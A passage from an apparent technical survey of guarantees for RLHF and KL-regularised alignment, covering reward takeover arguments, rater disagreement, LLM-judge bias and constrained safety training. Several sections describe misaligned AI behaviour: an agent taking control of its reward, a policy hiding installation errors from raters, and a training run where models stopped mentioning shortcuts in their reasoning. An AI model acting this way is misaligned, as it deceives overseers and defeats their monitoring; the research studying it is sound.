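Whether this is dangerous depends on what a near-maximal proxy reward involves. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get the highest reward permanently only by taking control of how its reward is set, and that is capable enough to recognise this. They cite earlier theoretical work to argue that such cases are plausible. The size of Δ also matters. In an ordinary programming language, a program that searches for reward-maximising plans would probably take hundreds of bits or more, and at 500 bits the limit is about 350 nats. The policies of Wang and colleagues in the previous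 section peaked at 27 to 39 nats. The theorem does not show that divergences of that size are unsafe, although there may be ways to get a high reward with less divergence than the limit. Long-running agents can diverge far more. At an average of 0.001 nats per token, the total reaches 1,000 nats after a million tokens, which is why Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track total divergence rather than divergence per token.

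They do not conclude that another measure of distance would be better. A limit of 0.1 on total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any event, would let a policy move 10% of its probability to an action the reference model never takes. They prove that under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that gain probability are those that maximise the proxy reward, even if the reference model is a perfect imitator.

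**The silent teacher.** Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student, played by the open model Mixtral-8x7B. The teacher's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, which a sentiment classifier scored from 0 to 1. Mixtral was also the teacher's reference model, and the researchers built the policy so that its divergence from Mixtral over a whole 256-token conversation could not exceed a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats.

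With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and an empty reply counts as neutral, with a score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start. Once a conversation contained a few empty turns, the reference model gave further empty turns a high probability, so continuing added little divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used almost the whole budget on the same switch and succeeded only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations.

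| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model against 20 nats | Reference model, 88.7% | Reference model, 96.0% |
| Reference model against 10 nats | Reference model, 84.7% | Reference model, 71.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

The researchers doubled the length of the conversations without changing the total divergence budget, which halved the average divergence per token. This did not make the teacher's behaviour more normal. Empty replies made up about the same share of its turns as before with a budget of 10 nats, and a larger share with 20.

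Cohen and colleagues note that e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and they doubt that a teacher stays silent like this in even one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral learned from. They infer that the trained policy is probably more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral imitates. The 22,000 figure applies to a policy that always stays silent. For a policy that stays silent half the time, the event bound at 10 nats allows a starting frequency as low as one in two billion. The inference is therefore less certain for the 10-nat teachers, which were only partly successful.

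As Cohen and colleagues say, the result was bad but not catastrophic. They consider both Mixtral and their training too weak to test the theorem directly. The experiment supports one part of the argument, that training can, with little divergence from the reference model, steer an imitator into a simple behaviour that people rarely show. It does not confirm that near-optimal behaviour is simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

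### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model as a remedy. It keeps a set of the most probable explanations of how the trusted people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these explanations assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

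Suppose two explanations are left. One gives three actions probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and the other gives them 50%, 48% and 2%. The cautious imitator gives them 50%, 30% and 0%, and asks for help the other 20% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two explanations, which gives the third action a positive probability that further training could increase.

If the correct explanation is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. Every log-ratio in the KL divergence is then at least as large as it would be with the people as the reference, so KL(policy ‖ people) is at most KL(policy ‖ imitator). A policy that stays close to the imitator therefore also stays close to the people, even though KL divergence has no triangle inequality, and an action that the people would never take stays at zero. The correct explanation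 stays in the set with a probability of at least 1 − δ if it was among the candidates from the start and the rule for dropping explanations is lenient enough. The method of Barla and colleagues described earlier also takes the lowest probability across several models, but it rescales the results instead of asking for help. In the example, rescaling would raise the second action to 37.5%, above the 30% that the first explanation assigns to it.

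Nobody has yet built such an imitator for language models. The exact version is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend an ensemble of models as a substitute where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant explanations. They accept that a policy kept this close to human behaviour may miss much of what a superhuman system could do. The imitator needs help less often over time, since the sum of the cubes of the help probabilities is finite, but a person has to be available whenever it asks. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) puts the caution into the agent's beliefs about reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a large negative reward possible. After a run of high rewards, it therefore has much to lose from a novel scheme and can hand control to a safe mentor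 instead.

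## What can be guaranteed when the raters are only stand-ins?

The bounds discussed so far take the proxy reward's errors as given. Many of those errors come from the proxy raters, who can disagree, share a bias, or see too little of what the model did. For each of these problems, researchers have worked out what could be learned from unlimited comparisons, and it is often not enough to answer the question that matters for safety.

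### One reward for raters who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a rater's choice but that the reward model never receives, such as who the rater is. Its example is an assistant for college applicants in the US. Most of the assistant's users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose these users are 80% of the total and lose 1 unit of reward when an answer mentions the grants, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grants then raises the average reward by 3.2 units.

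If all users choose what suits them, however, 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the grants out. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a reward difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer and β = 0.5, the KL-optimal policy leaves the grants out 94% of the time. The fitted difference reflects how many raters chose each answer, but not how much each of them had at stake.

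When there are more than two responses, the fitted reward ranks them by *Borda count*, the average probability that a response beats another one drawn from the comparison data. Setting the derivative of the fitting loss to zero shows why. For each response a,

Σ μ(y) · σ(r̂(a) − r̂(y)) = Σ μ(y) · P(a preferred to y),

where μ(y) is the share of response y in the data. The right side is the Borda count of a. The left side is the same increasing function of r̂(a) for every response, so a higher Borda count always means a higher fitted reward. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO produces the same order, in the ratio π/π₀.

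Borda count is an old voting rule with known faults. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that it can pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60% of the time, but B wins with an average win rate of 70% because everyone prefers it to C. If developers take C out of the comparisons, A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely reported that they preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

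The ranking can even depend on how often each response appears in the data. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses, whose average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4. When the third response makes up 2% of the data, DPO ranks the second response above the first. At 4%, it ranks the first above the second, even with unlimited data. They also estimated rewards for the answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing the mix of compared options could change the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the top option for 9%.

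Disagreement is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by their average reward if individual deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and a mild technical condition holds. The grants example violates the same-distribution assumption because low-income users deviate enormously on one answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, in general, no method can recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons that leave out the hidden context.

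The raters' instructions can also be hidden context. Raters chose the more helpful of two answers in half of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half separately and on both together, then tested them on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Scores the harmful answer above the safe one | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
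|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, scored by the low end of a predicted range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses *distributional preference learning*, which predicts a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. A helpful but harmful answer gets a wide distribution, because half of the data favours it and half does not. Scoring each answer by the first percentile of its distribution therefore penalises helpful but harmful answers. This roughly halves the failure rate without using any record of which instructions applied, but the rate is still more than three times that of the model trained on harmlessness alone.

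### How much average utility can be lost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much is lost when users disagree. In its model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. Users choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by a number that the paper calls β. This report calls it s, the *choice sharpness*, to avoid confusion with the unrelated KL penalty. A user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time at s = 1 and 99.3% of the time at s = 5.

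A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility achievable under a given KL cap, divided by the average utility of the policy the method returns under that cap. Gölz and colleagues take the worst case over all populations, reference models and caps, assuming unlimited data. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 5 means users may get only a fifth of the best achievable average utility.

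Suppose that s is 5 and that 20% of the people who ask the painkiller question take blood thinners. This minority values an answer with the bleeding warning at 1 and a shorter answer without it at 0. The other 80% value the shorter answer at 0.1 and the answer with the warning at 0. The answer with the warning has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the shorter one. But raters choose it only 50.1% of the time, because the minority nearly always picks it and the majority, whose preference is weak, picks it 38% of the time.

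A tiny change in the size of the groups makes the split exactly even, and then one anonymous comparison per user cannot reveal which answer has the higher average utility. If there are many short answers and only one with the warning, a method that has to guess will almost certainly choose a short one and lose a factor of about 2.5. Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

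(s/2) · (1 + e⁻ˢ)/(1 − e⁻ˢ),

which is 2.53 at s = 5 and close to s/2 when s is large.

*Nash learning from human feedback* reaches this limit. It fits no reward. Two policies under the same KL cap play a game, and each scores when raters prefer its response to the other's. The method returns an equilibrium policy, whose responses win at least half the time on average against any other policy under the cap. For a user with utilities u and v for two responses,

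σ(s(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ (s/4) · u − (σ(s) − 1/2) · v.

Let u be the utility of the equilibrium policy's response and v the utility of the best policy's response. The left side is at least zero when averaged over users and responses, so the best policy's average utility is at most (s/4)/(σ(s) − 1/2) times the equilibrium policy's. This factor equals the limit above.

RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, have weaker guarantees.

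| Method | Distortion without a KL cap, for large s | Distortion with a KL cap |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between about s and s²/4 | Can grow exponentially with s |

The exponential loss arises when the comparisons mostly involve a response that the policy cannot give. In the next example, based on a construction by Gölz and colleagues, s is 10 and 2 in 10,000 users disagree with everyone else.

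| Response | Utility for the minority | Utility for the majority | Average utility | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.022% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.025% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | – |

Suppose C appears 50,000 times as often in the comparisons as A or B. The fitted reward then depends mainly on how A and B do against C, and B does slightly better. If the reference model gives A half the time, B half the time and C never, a KL cap of ln 2 allows a policy that always gives A or one that always gives B. RLHF chooses B, which has 1/500 of A's average utility. Nash learning chooses A because 73% of raters prefer it to B in a direct comparison.

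This failure requires the compared responses to differ greatly from the reference model's own. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when they match, but developers who reuse public datasets cannot count on a match. If the two responses in each pair are also correlated, the distortion of RLHF is unbounded at any fixed s.

Even the best possible distortion gives only a weak safety guarantee. At s = 5, Nash learning may deliver only 40% of the achievable average utility. The theorem also does not restrict who bears the loss, so a policy that omits the bleeding warning could satisfy the bound.

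### Knowing more about the raters

Shirali and colleagues ask what developers could recover if they knew more about who gave each label. They seek the KL-optimal policy for the average reward across user types. Developers cannot identify this policy from anonymous comparisons alone.

One of their examples has three equally common types of reader, who judge summaries of different lengths.

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average reward |
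|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks it first, by 0.013. The logistic curve flattens at large differences, so two mild preferences for the medium summary outweigh one strong preference against it.

Developers can partly correct for differences between raters if the data show which pairs of labels came from the same person. They can then train a model to predict how often one person would give both labels. Its predictions let them estimate how much reward differences vary between people, which they cannot do from anonymous labels. Adding a term for this variance to the DPO loss corrects the first-order error from treating everyone as the same. In a simulation, the corrected policy moved toward responses with the highest average reward, while ordinary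 DPO favoured a compromise.

If someone from every user type labels every pair, the difference in average reward can be recovered exactly, but only from the unanimous labels. If the types choose independently by the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that they all prefer one response rather than all preferring the other are exp(sum of their reward differences). Dividing the log-odds by the number of types gives the difference in average reward. In the summary example, all three types agree on only 9% of comparisons between medium and long. When they agree, they choose the long summary by 2.7 to 1, so the log-odds are 1 and the average difference is one third, as in the table.

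Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this direct kind that finds the right policy has to discard every pair on which the types disagree, even though those pairs show the conflict most clearly. When they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on data with three simulated types, using unanimous labels raised DPO's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. To waste less data, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and using the result to relabel the data. Both approaches require developers to know the relevant types before they collect labels. If nobody identified a group, such as people with a rare medical condition, its preferences would still be averaged into those of a larger group.

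### Raters who share a bias

As with ensembles of reward models, adding more raters does not remove an error they all share. Suppose 1% of prompts concern drug interactions, and raters choose the more confident answer to these prompts 60% of the time. The confident answers could be better, or they could leave out risks the raters do not know about. The comparisons look the same in both cases, as in Zhao's argument about prompts that training never covers. If γ is the average reward lost by following the policy for the wrong case, every method loses at least γ/2 in one of the two cases, no matter how much data it has.

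Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, presents a two-worlds theorem of this kind. Let α be the share of prompts on which feedback is biased, n the number of comparisons, and ε the distance of the label probabilities from 50%. The theorem states that the worst-case loss is at least

(γ/4) · exp(−nα · 4ε · atanh(2ε)).

This limit shrinks to zero as n grows, whereas the loss in the drug example does not, because the paper's proof doesn't match its description. In the description, labels favour the better answer with probability 1/2 + ε in one world and 1/2 − ε in the other. Since the better answer also switches between the worlds, the labels would follow the same pattern in both, as in the drug example. The proof assumes that the labels differ between the worlds, so a method can identify the right world from enough of them. The limit therefore measures how slowly a method learns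 from weak but informative labels. With α at 1% and ε at 0.1, reducing the worst-case loss to 1% of γ takes at least 4,000 comparisons.

Gaikwad also considers a *calibration oracle*, which flags the prompts where feedback is biased. If the labels are informative, a majority vote over about 230 comparisons on flagged prompts achieves the same 1%, but finding those prompts requires searching through about 23,000. If the labels are misleading, the flag is not enough because the developer still doesn't know whether to follow the majority or reverse it.

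The flag does show where better labels would be most useful. Suppose an expert judges drug interactions correctly 90% of the time, and the raters are biased in the same direction on all of these prompts. By the same majority-vote bound, 15 expert labels on flagged prompts are enough. Without the flag, the expert would have to label about 1,500 randomly chosen prompts to reach 15 relevant ones. Gaikwad suggests flagging prompts on which two preference models disagree, or on which a model's predictions fail an audit. Comparing the models won't reveal a bias they share, so the audit needs labels from someone other than the raters.

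### Can developers correct the bias of an AI judge?

Many developers now use a language model as the judge because it costs far less than people do. These judges often favour long or well-formatted answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o-mini always preferred the more elaborate of two answers with equal content. The paper also proves that the comparisons do not contain the information needed to estimate this bias and subtract it.

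Let q be the quality of an answer, and let v be 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. Let c be the judge's taste for elaboration and k its preference for whichever answer comes first. The judge prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b with probability

σ(q_a − q_b + c(v_a − v_b) + k).

Now add any number δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract δ from c. The expression inside the brackets becomes

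(q_a + δv_a) − (q_b + δv_b) + (c − δ)(v_a − v_b) + k,

where the terms in δ cancel. Every comparison has the same probability as before, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two explanations. For example, a terse answer may have a quality of 2 and an elaborate one a quality of 1, with a judge that adds 2 for elaboration. Ignoring order, that judge picks the elaborate answer 73% of the time. A judge with no taste for elaboration would do the same if the elaborate answer had a quality of 3.

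The preference for position, k, doesn't have this problem because developers can show the same pair in both orders. The proof applies to human raters as well as machine judges, and v can stand for confidence, flattery or any other fixed feature of an answer, not just elaboration. However, the proof assumes that each answer has its own separate quality score. A reward model that links the scores of similar answers may produce a definite split between quality and taste, but that split depends on assumptions built into the model.

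Xu and colleagues confirmed the result on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. Each time they changed the assumed value of c and refitted the quality scores, the fit was exactly as good. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

Software that reports a corrected score still has to choose a value of c. The standard statistical approach starts with a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data that large values are unlikely. Xu and colleagues show that using this prior means attributing any part of an answer's apparent quality that correlates with elaboration to bias. This is right if elaborate answers are no better than terse ones on average.

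They tested such a correction on fifteen judges, using sets of 30 factual answers in which exactly five were fully correct. The table shows what share of those five each judge ranked in the top five.

| Judge | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.80 | 1.00 |
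| Phi-4 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The gains for the cheaper judges are large, but Xu and colleagues built the answers so that elaboration was unrelated to quality, which made the correction's assumption true by design. On two existing datasets where longer answers tend to be better, the correction lowered the share of top answers found. The share fell from 0.52 to 0.43 on SummEval, a collection of summaries with human scores, and from 0.58 to 0.52 on Nectar, a collection of ranked chatbot answers. The stronger judges' perfect scores are also limited evidence, because Xu and colleagues tested two of the seven on a single set of answers.

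One remedy is to collect a few comparisons from a source the developer trusts and apply the correction only if it agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more of these comparisons, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials at each number tested. Because the trials reused 60 sets of answers, Xu and colleagues put the upper limit on the failure rate at 6.0%. The rule also often left out useful corrections, applying them 34% of the time with ten comparisons and 59% of the time with forty.

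The other remedy is paired renderings, which means writing the same content in a terse and an elaborate version. Both versions have the same quality, so q cancels when the judge compares them, and the choice depends only on c and k. If the judge picks the elaborate version 88% of the time, after allowing for order, c is 2. Xu and colleagues measured how much the data favoured the best value of c over values 1 unit away. For ordinary comparisons this was zero at every sample size, while for paired ones it grew from 10.8 nats with 8 pieces of content to 172.7 with 40.

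Pairing requires that the longer version add no substance. Empty phrases meet this requirement, but a bleeding warning doesn't, because it makes the painkiller answer both longer and better. Developers also have to know which feature to vary. If they measure only a judge's preference for elaboration, its preference for confident wording is still counted in the apparent quality.

The same result limits any method for correcting or bounding a judge's bias from comparisons alone. Suppose an elaborate answer appears better than a terse one by 1 unit, and c is the judge's bias toward the elaborate answer. If c is between 0 and 0.5, the elaborate answer is truly better by at least 0.5. If c can be anywhere from 0 to 2, its true advantage lies between −1 and 1, and the comparison doesn't show which answer is better. The limit on c has to come from trusted labels, a paired design or an assumption,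 so the guarantee is no stronger than that source.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

An unbiased rater can still be wrong about events they did not see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who see only some of an agent's work, such as a log file. Each rater forms a belief about what happened and chooses according to the average reward under that belief. Given unlimited comparisons, RLHF then learns how good the agent's work looks instead of how good it is.

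Let J be a policy's true expected reward and J_obs its apparent one. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which raters overestimate the policy's results, counting the cases where they judge correctly or too low as zero, and let E⁻ be the average underestimate, defined in the same way. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

If RLHF's optimal policy is not truly optimal, it has a higher J_obs and a lower J than a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not choose. It must therefore have a larger E⁺, a smaller E⁻, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case *deceptive inflation*, where the policy looks better partly because raters overestimate it more. They call the second *overjustification*, where the policy gives up true reward and raters underestimate it less. They prove that at least one of the two must occur, under both RLHF and DPO, if the same events always produce the same observations.

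In a simplified version of their main example, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. The installation succeeds 60% of the time, for a reward of 1. A visible failure gives −1, a hidden failure gives −2 because the user can't fix it, and skipping the task gives 0. If the log is blank, raters think there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it skipped the task, so they estimate an expected reward of −0.4.

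| Behaviour | True reward | Apparent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Install and hide errors | −0.20 | 0.44 |
| Skip the installation | 0.00 | −0.40 |

If the reference model chooses each behaviour a third of the time, the KL-optimal policy at β = 0.1 hides errors 92% of the time. Showing errors would look better to raters only if they thought a blank log meant a hidden failure at least half the time. But in another example, where a successful installation normally leaves no message, raters who distrust silence lead the agent to produce long logs that nobody wants to read.

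**Modelling what raters believe.** If developers know exactly what raters believe after each observation, they can fit a reward that accounts for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that the raters' comparisons then determine the total reward of each sequence of events up to a constant and an *ambiguity*, the set of changes in reward that leave the value raters expect after each observation the same. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so comparisons determine only the average value of those two outcomes, weighted by how likely raters think each one is. A reward can therefore fit the data perfectly and still give an enormous value to success with error messages turned off.

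Modelling the raters' beliefs led to the optimal policy in three of four small simulations where ordinary RLHF failed. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the data left some ambiguity. They also prove that, if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Measuring raters' beliefs would be difficult, since people do not form a belief about every detail of a complex system.

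**Penalising what a model writes.** Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out how a model got its result. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to this reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

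| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms for shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest a shortcut | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the features of the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning roughly quadrupled, while those mentioned fell by only about a tenth. A developer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

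The optimality formula implies that even a small penalty for admitting shortcuts can make a policy mention them less often. If an admitted shortcut and an unmentioned one earn the same reward except for this penalty, the KL-optimal policy multiplies the odds of not mentioning the shortcut by exp(penalty/β). A penalty of 1.5β raises the share of shortcuts that go unmentioned from 11.2% to 36.4%. The policy would still be exactly optimal for its reward, but it would give developers less warning of what it does.

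The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the case to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

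## Do explicit safety constraints give a stronger guarantee?

Up to this point, one reward has had to express everything developers want, including safety. They can instead score harm separately and set a limit on it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this approach to language models. They wanted to maximise a reward for helpfulness while keeping the cost of every possible response at or below zero. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to ensure that for all responses, so they settled for a limit on the average. With the KL penalty included, the problem is to

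maximise E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d,

where c is the score from the cost model and d is the limit.

Raters ranked the same responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. They also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. Without the labels, a cost limit of zero would be meaningless, because comparisons determine costs, like rewards, only up to an added constant. The training loss treats unsafe responses as more harmful than an imaginary borderline response with a cost of zero, and safe responses as less harmful.

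Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of data collection and training, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The share of responses that raters labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on a set of evaluation prompts that included attacks by the researchers. This is good evidence that the method reduces harm, but it does not guarantee safety.

### The price of a limit

The standard way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight, the multiplier λ ≥ 0. The result is the *Lagrangian*:

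L(π, λ) = E[r̂] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ(E[c] − d)

For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so this is the KL-regularised objective with r̂ − λc as the reward. The optimality theorem then gives the best policy directly:

π_λ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp([r̂(x, y) − λc(x, y)]/β) / Z_λ(x)

If some λ gives π_λ an expected cost of exactly d, then no policy within the limit has a higher J. As with a cap on divergence, a policy within the limit that had a higher J would also have a higher L, which is impossible because π_λ maximises L.

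To find this λ, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* minimises the *dual function*, the highest value of L for each λ:

g(λ) = β · E[ln Z_λ(x)] + λd

Its slope is d minus the expected cost of π_λ, and its curvature is the variance of the cost divided by β, averaged over prompts. Since a variance is never negative, the expected cost never increases as λ rises, so a developer can find the right λ by repeatedly halving the search range. If the policy already meets the limit at λ = 0, the constraint has no effect.

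*Strong duality* means that the lowest value of g equals the best J within the limit. It holds under the *Slater condition*, which requires that some policy have an expected cost strictly below the limit. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* that this condition is easy to satisfy with a model that refuses anything risky. Like the optimality theorem, the argument ranges over all policies.

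In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, let the harmful answer have a cost of 1 and the other two a cost of 0. The expected cost is then the probability of the harmful answer.

| λ | Useful | Evasive | Harmful | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.1% | 4.4% | 45.5% | −0.87 |
| 1 | 82.6% | 7.3% | 10.2% | 0.52 |
| 2.21 | 91.0% | 8.0% | 1.0% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 91.9% | 8.1% | 0.03% | 0.92 |

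Limiting the harmful answer to 1%, its original frequency, requires a λ of about 2.21. The proxy reward still overrates that answer, but the penalty now outweighs the error. The highest achievable J falls from 1.09 to 0.81. Relaxing the limit to 2% would recover about 0.02 of that loss, roughly λ times the change in the limit, which is why economists call such a multiplier a *shadow price*.

The improvement depends on the cost model. If it gives the harmful answer a cost of 0, the factor exp(−λc/β) for that answer is 1 at every λ. The measured cost is then zero, so the policy meets the limit even though 45.5% of its answers are harmful. With a cost of 0.02, the expected cost is 0.009, which is still within the limit, so the right λ is still zero. False alarms can make the policy evasive. If the cost model gives both the harmful and the useful answer a cost of 1, perhaps because the useful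 answer mentions bleeding, the policy meets the limit by giving the evasive answer 99% of the time.

### Finding the multiplier

**One objective after the other.** Wachi and colleagues' method, SACPO, first runs DPO on helpfulness comparisons. It then runs DPO on safety comparisons, with the first result as the reference model and a penalty strength of β/λ. Developers can split the training this way because exp([r̂ − λc]/β) is the product of exp(r̂/β) and exp(−λc/β). In the example, the first step raises the harmful answer's probability to 45.5%, and the second divides its odds by 83, which brings the probability down to 1%. In theory the order of the steps does not matter. In the experiments, the two orders usually gave comparable models, but the results differed noticeably when β/λ was 0.01.

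SACPO does not determine λ. A practical variant trains one model for helpfulness alone and another with a deliberately large λ, averages their weights in several proportions, and tests the resulting mixtures to choose one. No theorem establishes which mixture meets a given safety limit. With GPT-4 as judge, SACPO did better than Safe RLHF on both helpfulness (129 ordinary prompts) and harmlessness (83 hostile prompts).

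Wachi and colleagues also bound how far the policy can exceed the safety limit when its estimated safety scores meet it. They assume the true reward and safety scores are linear in known features. Suppose both estimates are off by at most 0.05 on every response, and λ is correctly set to 1. The bound is then 0.05 · exp(0.2/β), which is 0.37 at β = 0.1 and about 24 million at β = 0.01. But if no safety estimate is off by more than 0.05, the true average safety score is within 0.05 of the estimated average, so the policy can exceed the limit by at most 0.05 at any β. The exponential appears because the theorem uses errors on the optimal policy's responses. A developer who can measure errors on the trained policy's own responses can use the simpler bound.

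Safe RLHF adjusts λ while it trains the policy, raising λ when the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) explains why this can fail. Each update to the policy or λ depends on the other's latest value, so the two can circle the solution without converging. The usual theorems cover only the average of all the policies produced during training, but developers deploy the last one.

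The paper's toy problem has two responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the policy may give the first at most 30% of the time. The reference model is already at that limit, β is 0.05, and the right λ is 1. At λ = 0.9, the KL-optimal policy gives the first response 76% of the time, and at λ = 1.1 it does so 5% of the time. Small changes in λ therefore cause large changes in behaviour when β is small. In the paper's test of this problem, the standard updates kept oscillating.

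Li and colleagues add a prediction of the next move to each update. They prove that if each update is exact and can choose any policy, the final policy and multiplier approach the solution, and a bound on the remaining distance is multiplied by a constant ρ < 1 at each update. The proof assumes the Slater condition, bounded rewards and a reference model that gives every response some probability. For a real network, the final policy reaches only a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size is up to 2/(1 − ρ) times a term for errors in each update, or 200 times if ρ is 0.99. A policy in this neighbourhood can still exceed the safety limit.

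In Li and colleagues' experiments with Alpaca-7B, the new method met the constraint while the standard one became less safe. But they had deliberately chosen large training steps that destabilise the standard method, so the result shows that the new method tolerates bad settings, not that it outperforms a well-tuned standard method. They also used PPO for the policy and applied the prediction only to λ, so the algorithm they tested differs slightly from the one in the theorem.

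**Fixing λ in advance.** Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a penalty that disappears once the policy meets the limit:

E[r̂] − λ · max(E[c] − d, 0)

They prove that the optimal policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest reward. A policy over the limit by more than ε would lose more than R_max in penalties, so it would score below any policy within the limit. This proof works only if rewards are never negative. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, as the theorem's statement allows, the required λ doubles.

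For rewards between 0 and 3 and an ε of 0.01, the theorem requires a λ of 300. By duality, when the KL term is included, any λ above the optimal multiplier (2.21 in the example) is enough to make the constrained optimum the exact solution, with no violation. But the developer would have to know that multiplier.

Pandit and colleagues chose λ by experiment instead of deriving it from the bound. At λ = 30, their cost model classified all the tested responses as safe, but helpfulness dropped considerably. Training evidently did not reach the exact optimum, where a larger λ would not reduce helpfulness because the penalty is zero once the policy meets the limit.

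**Setting λ when the model is used.** *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model unchanged. Its method, LARA, estimates λ from several reference-model responses to each prompt in a small set, then passes r̂ − λc to an existing method for choosing responses. The paper treats the guarantee as exact for best-of-N sampling and as heuristic for methods that steer the model token by token.

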